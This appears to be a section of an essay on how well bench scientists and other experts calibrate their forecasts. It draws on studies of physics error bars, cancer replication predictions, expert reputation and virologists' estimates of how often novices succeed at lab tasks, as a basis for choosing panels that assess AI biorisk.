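Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, says in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015) that in science, as in love, "distance lends enchantment". From far away, a piece of research looks either perfect or plainly wrong. The people doing it know how much skill an experiment takes, so when an attempt to repeat one fails, they can't be sure whether the original result was false or the second team did the work badly.

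Collins based this on interviews about Joseph Weber's disputed claim to have detected gravitational waves. He recalls in *The book, the author, the community and expertise* (2016) that he went from laboratory to laboratory in 1972 to interview eight scientists. He interviewed another 14 in 1975 and 1976. His 1985 book, *Changing Order*, combines this case with one on scientists trying to copy a type of laser and another on experiments in the paranormal.

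Two of these three cases were open controversies, where insiders could hardly avoid hearing each other's doubts. Scientists in a quieter field may be much surer of themselves. Weber is also an awkward example, since he was as close to the work as anyone and was convinced he had found the waves, though physicists now generally think he hadn't.

Neither sociologist checked anyone's confidence against outcomes. Only a nuclear war could have shown how accurate the missiles would be in use. The engineers who doubted them may have been too doubtful, which would be as much a calibration error as an officer's overconfidence. The interviews are good evidence that people who do the work express more doubt, but they don't show whether it is the right amount.

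*Species identification by experts and non-experts* reports on 47 people who judged whether pairs of bumblebee pictures showed the same species. Those with more years of experience answered "don't know" more often (a correlation of 0.54). They gave fewer wrong answers, but apparently fewer right ones too. Experience seems to have made them more cautious, which is useful if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. The results don't show that they were better at telling the bees apart.

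How close a panellist is to the work also depends on the question. A virologist produces knowledge about viruses but only uses other people's claims about LLMs, and the reverse is true of an AI researcher. A theorist who simulates molecular tools may know where the simulation is unreliable but still assume a clean diamond surface that an experimenter can't produce. If the certainty trough is right, panellists will tend to be too sure about the steps next to the ones they work on.

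### Error bars that were too narrow

Physics offers a stricter test of experimentalists' confidence, because physicists publish a measurement with an error bar, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. When better instruments later give a much more accurate value, anyone can check whether it falls inside the old range.

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared later values of fundamental constants, such as the speed of light, and of subatomic particle properties with the uncertainty ranges reported earlier. About 2% of later values should fall outside a 98% range, but for 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% did. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

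If the errors followed a bell curve, the error bars should have been about 28% wider for a 7% miss rate, nearly 60% wider for a 14% miss rate, and four times as wide for the worst set.

The usual explanation is systematic error. If a kitchen scale reads 5% too high, weighing a bag of flour a hundred times gives a precise average that is still 5% too high. A physicist can calculate the scatter between repeated measurements but must use judgment to allow for faults that affect all of them. A bench scientist who has done a procedure hundreds of times in one laboratory could make the same mistake by giving a narrow range for its success rate across all laboratories.

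These results look less bad for experimentalists when compared with how people usually estimate. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only about half the time. By the same bell-curve calculation, those ranges would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. Most of the physicists' sets did better than that, though measuring something is easier than guessing it. The physicists' error bars are also consistent with the certainty trough, because producers can be too confident and still be less confident than users.

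### Cancer researchers and five replications

Assessing a threat pathway is closer to estimating whether someone else's experiment will work. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts and 58 trainees (graduate students and postdoctoral researchers) to predict the results of the first six mouse studies in a large project to repeat published cancer experiments. Participants saw the original paper, the main result and the plan for repeating it. They then estimated the probabilities that the repeat would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction and that the effect would be at least as large as the original.

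On average, the experts answered 75% for significance and 50% for size. Five of the six studies had results by the time of the paper, and none succeeded on either measure.

The table shows the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Only the first of the two surveys included trainees, so a fair comparison is between them and the experts who took that survey.

| Forecasters | Significant effect | Effect at least as large |
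|---|---|---|
| All experts | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Experts on studies close to their own work | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Experts on other studies | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Experts, first survey | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Trainees, first survey | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Anyone who always answers 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every group was much less accurate about significance than someone who answered 50% each time would have been. Experts were more accurate than trainees about significance, but not about effect size. Experts did slightly worse on studies close to their own work, although the 95% range for that difference just includes zero. More confident experts were less accurate about significance.

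Experts with a higher h-index were somewhat more accurate. (A scientist with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) The experts with the highest h-indices averaged a score of 0.17, clearly better than they would have scored by always answering 50%.

Every replication failed, so any pessimist would have scored well. The distinguished scientists gave lower forecasts, which could mean that they understood these experiments better or that they are gloomier about experiments in general. Benjamin and colleagues couldn't test whether anyone could tell which studies would replicate. They mention that economists' forecasts had correlated with replication results in their own field, while psychologists' had not. Five failures in one field are therefore a poor guide to how well experts forecast in general.

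Benjamin and colleagues found their experts by searching for people who had cited the original papers or written similar ones, which may explain why the specialists were more optimistic. People who cite a result often rely on it without having done the experiment, and that makes them users in MacKenzie's sense. The specialists' optimism may therefore be an example of the certainty trough rather than evidence against it.

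It is also unclear whether the researchers trusted the original results too much or underestimated how hard it would be for another laboratory to repeat them. Only the second mistake resembles misjudging a novice. Benjamin and colleagues say their study wasn't designed to separate the two, but they point out that critics attacked the methods of two replications in particular, and these had the second and third highest forecasts for significance. If the critics were right, the forecasters failed to anticipate the problems with those methods.

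The project set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but completed 50 from 23, according to Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. One problem was that the data needed to plan the comparison were public for only four of the 193. The forecasters answered on the assumption that the replication would happen. In a chain of steps, completing the replication would be a separate step, with a success rate of 26%.

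### Reputation and accuracy

Hands-on experience doesn't guarantee good forecasts, and choosing the most respected practitioners may not help. Burgman and colleagues asked 123 life scientists in six workshops five to ten factual questions each, and found that reputation was a poor guide to accuracy. In some workshops, participants had only about a minute each to introduce themselves before they rated themselves and one another. Their self-ratings closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them (correlation 0.85).

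None of the six workshops showed a statistically significant correlation between a person's rating and their accuracy. But a workshop of 21 people needs a correlation of about 0.43 to reach significance, so the test could easily miss a weak one. The average correlation across the workshops, with more weight for the larger ones, is positive both before and after discussion, at about 0.18, which explains about 3% of the variation in accuracy. Reputation may therefore indicate accuracy, but much less than the participants thought. In five of the six workshops, the group's average answer after discussion was about as good as the top-rated person's or better. In the other, that person did slightly better than the group.

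DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics and non-experts to forecast how people would perform a task under 15 payments and psychological incentives. The average academic forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of individual forecasts. Academics predicted the results better than non-experts did, but were no better at ranking the 15 incentives. Citations, academic rank, field and experience with the setting did not correlate with accuracy.

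Experience with the setting is the closest of these to hands-on experience, so this finding is fairly discouraging for anyone who chooses panelists for their hands-on experience. But the forecasts were about motivation, which everyone has some experience of. Practical experience might matter more for a task that most people have never seen. DellaVigna and Pope also found that a forecaster's demonstrated ability helped predict accuracy, which supports using seed questions.

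The Great Barrier Reef study by Hemming and colleagues has one result in favour of a conventional credential. The 54 participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't, typically by the equivalent of about two of the 13 questions. But this was one of many comparisons, and having given expert advice on the reef before made no clear difference.

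### Three skills that come apart

To estimate how likely a novice is to complete a task, a bench scientist must know the work, predict how someone else will do at it, and express doubt as a probability. A scientist can be good at one of these and bad at the others, partly because a career at the bench gives much more practice in some than in others.

Bench scientists constantly find out whether their own experiments worked. Collins adds that physicists work hard to find out why an experiment failed, while biologists throw it away and start again. This is a broad generalisation, but a biologist who works that way might have a good idea of how often a procedure fails without knowing what would fix it. That biologist could help estimate a baseline but might be much less help in judging uplift, which depends on whether an LLM's advice would prevent the failures.

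To predict how well other people will do a task, a scientist needs to know about those people as well as the task. Scientists who teach beginners see how they do, at least while the beginners remain in the laboratory, but those who work alone or with experienced colleagues don't. Neither group is likely to hear much about strangers who try the work without help.

McKenzie and colleagues distinguished between knowing a subject and expressing doubt about it. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals to give 90% confidence ranges for 40 quantities, half about the university and half about the technology industry. Each group therefore answered as experts on one set and as novices on the other, so a difference in age or education is unlikely to explain the result.

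Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. Suppose a local's guess at a town's population is off by 2,000 and a visitor's is off by 20,000. If the local gives a range 3,000 wide centred on the guess, and the visitor gives one 30,000 wide, both ranges miss the true figure, but the local's answer is far more useful.

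In a second experiment, both experts and novices wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices. An organiser who makes the same assumption will treat a bench scientist's narrow range as a sign of reliability. It would be better to take the middle of the range seriously but doubt that the range is wide enough.

People can get better at expressing uncertainty. McKenzie and colleagues describe an older study of auditors whose 98% ranges for account balances contained the true figure 93% of the time, the same rate as for Henrion and Fischhoff's particle properties. The auditors were estimating something from their normal work and had received detailed training in probability. Because the study had no comparison group, we can't tell which of these helped. Weather forecasters are also quite well calibrated, and they find out the next day whether they were right. Bench scientists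 get equally quick feedback on their experiments, but they seldom write down a probability beforehand to check against the result.

### Why experts misjudge beginners

The virologists' median forecast for novices without LLMs was 30%, compared with an actual success rate of 6.6%. Several explanations are plausible, and Parry and colleagues didn't test them against each other.

Inexperience with probabilities is the best-documented general weakness, but it doesn't fit this error very well. The kind of overconfidence that McKenzie and colleagues measured makes ranges too narrow, but doesn't by itself raise their midpoints. Someone who rarely uses small percentages might still say 30% when they mean "not many", whereas superforecasters are used to distinguishing 5% from 15%. But biosecurity experts presumably have no more practice with probabilities than virologists do, and their median was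 lower than the virologists'.

Perhaps experts forget how hard their skills were to learn. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge and have found it in other settings. It could explain the virologists' forecasts, but there is no direct evidence that it does. It couldn't explain much of the cancer researchers' error, because the people repeating those experiments were professionals.

Another possibility is that experts picture the people and laboratories they know. A virologist's idea of a beginner is probably a student who chose the subject, gets help when something goes wrong and may leave if they do badly. The trial's novices worked alone with minimal instructions. Similarly, a cancer researcher may imagine a replication in a laboratory as well equipped for that experiment as their own. So far, the only support for this explanation is that it fits both sets of forecasts better than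 the others do.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest a fourth explanation, also untested, that experts think through the details of the case in front of them and neglect how often similar attempts succeed. A virologist who can see how each task should go may find success easy to imagine. Superforecasters can't go into that much detail, which could help them if it makes them start from how often beginners generally succeed.

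Training in probability would help if experts have trouble with small percentages, but a fuller description of the novices would help more if experts are picturing their own students. Asking respondents how many beginners they have taught, and under what conditions, would help an organiser tell which problem they have.

### "Virologist" is only a job title

The virologists' forecasts also count against a simple reading of the certainty trough. If virologists are the producers, they should have been the most doubtful, but they were the most optimistic. The trough may not apply here because it concerns confidence in a technology or a scientific claim. A scientist can have many doubts about a published result and still think that a beginner could learn the methods behind it.

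Nobody knows which respondents were producers, because Parry and colleagues sorted people by profession, not by whether they had done the tasks in the trial. A senior virologist may not have worked at a bench for twenty years, or may study viruses entirely on a computer, while a biosecurity expert may have spent five years doing those tasks before moving into policy. None of the other AI risk panels described so far sorted its members by whether they had attempted the step in question either. The biorisk survey of 46 experts came closer by recording whether people had expertise in laboratory biology, but that category still covers a whole field.

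Labels this rough can hide a large difference between people who have done a task and people who haven't. Suppose everyone who has done it forecasts a 10% success rate for novices and everyone else forecasts 30%. If 70% of the virologists and 40% of the biosecurity experts have done it, the two groups' averages are 16% and 22%, respectively. The 20-point difference shows up as a six-point gap, which would be easy to miss in groups of 17 and 30. If virologists were also more optimistic for some unrelated reason, their average could be the higher one even though hands-on experience had made people more cautious.

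The comparison between experimentalists and theorists on AI threats is therefore still indirect. The virologists' result is a reason not to assume that a practitioner's estimate is right, but it can't show that practical experience makes forecasts worse. A survey could make the comparison more direct by asking respondents how many times they had attempted the task, how recently and with what success.
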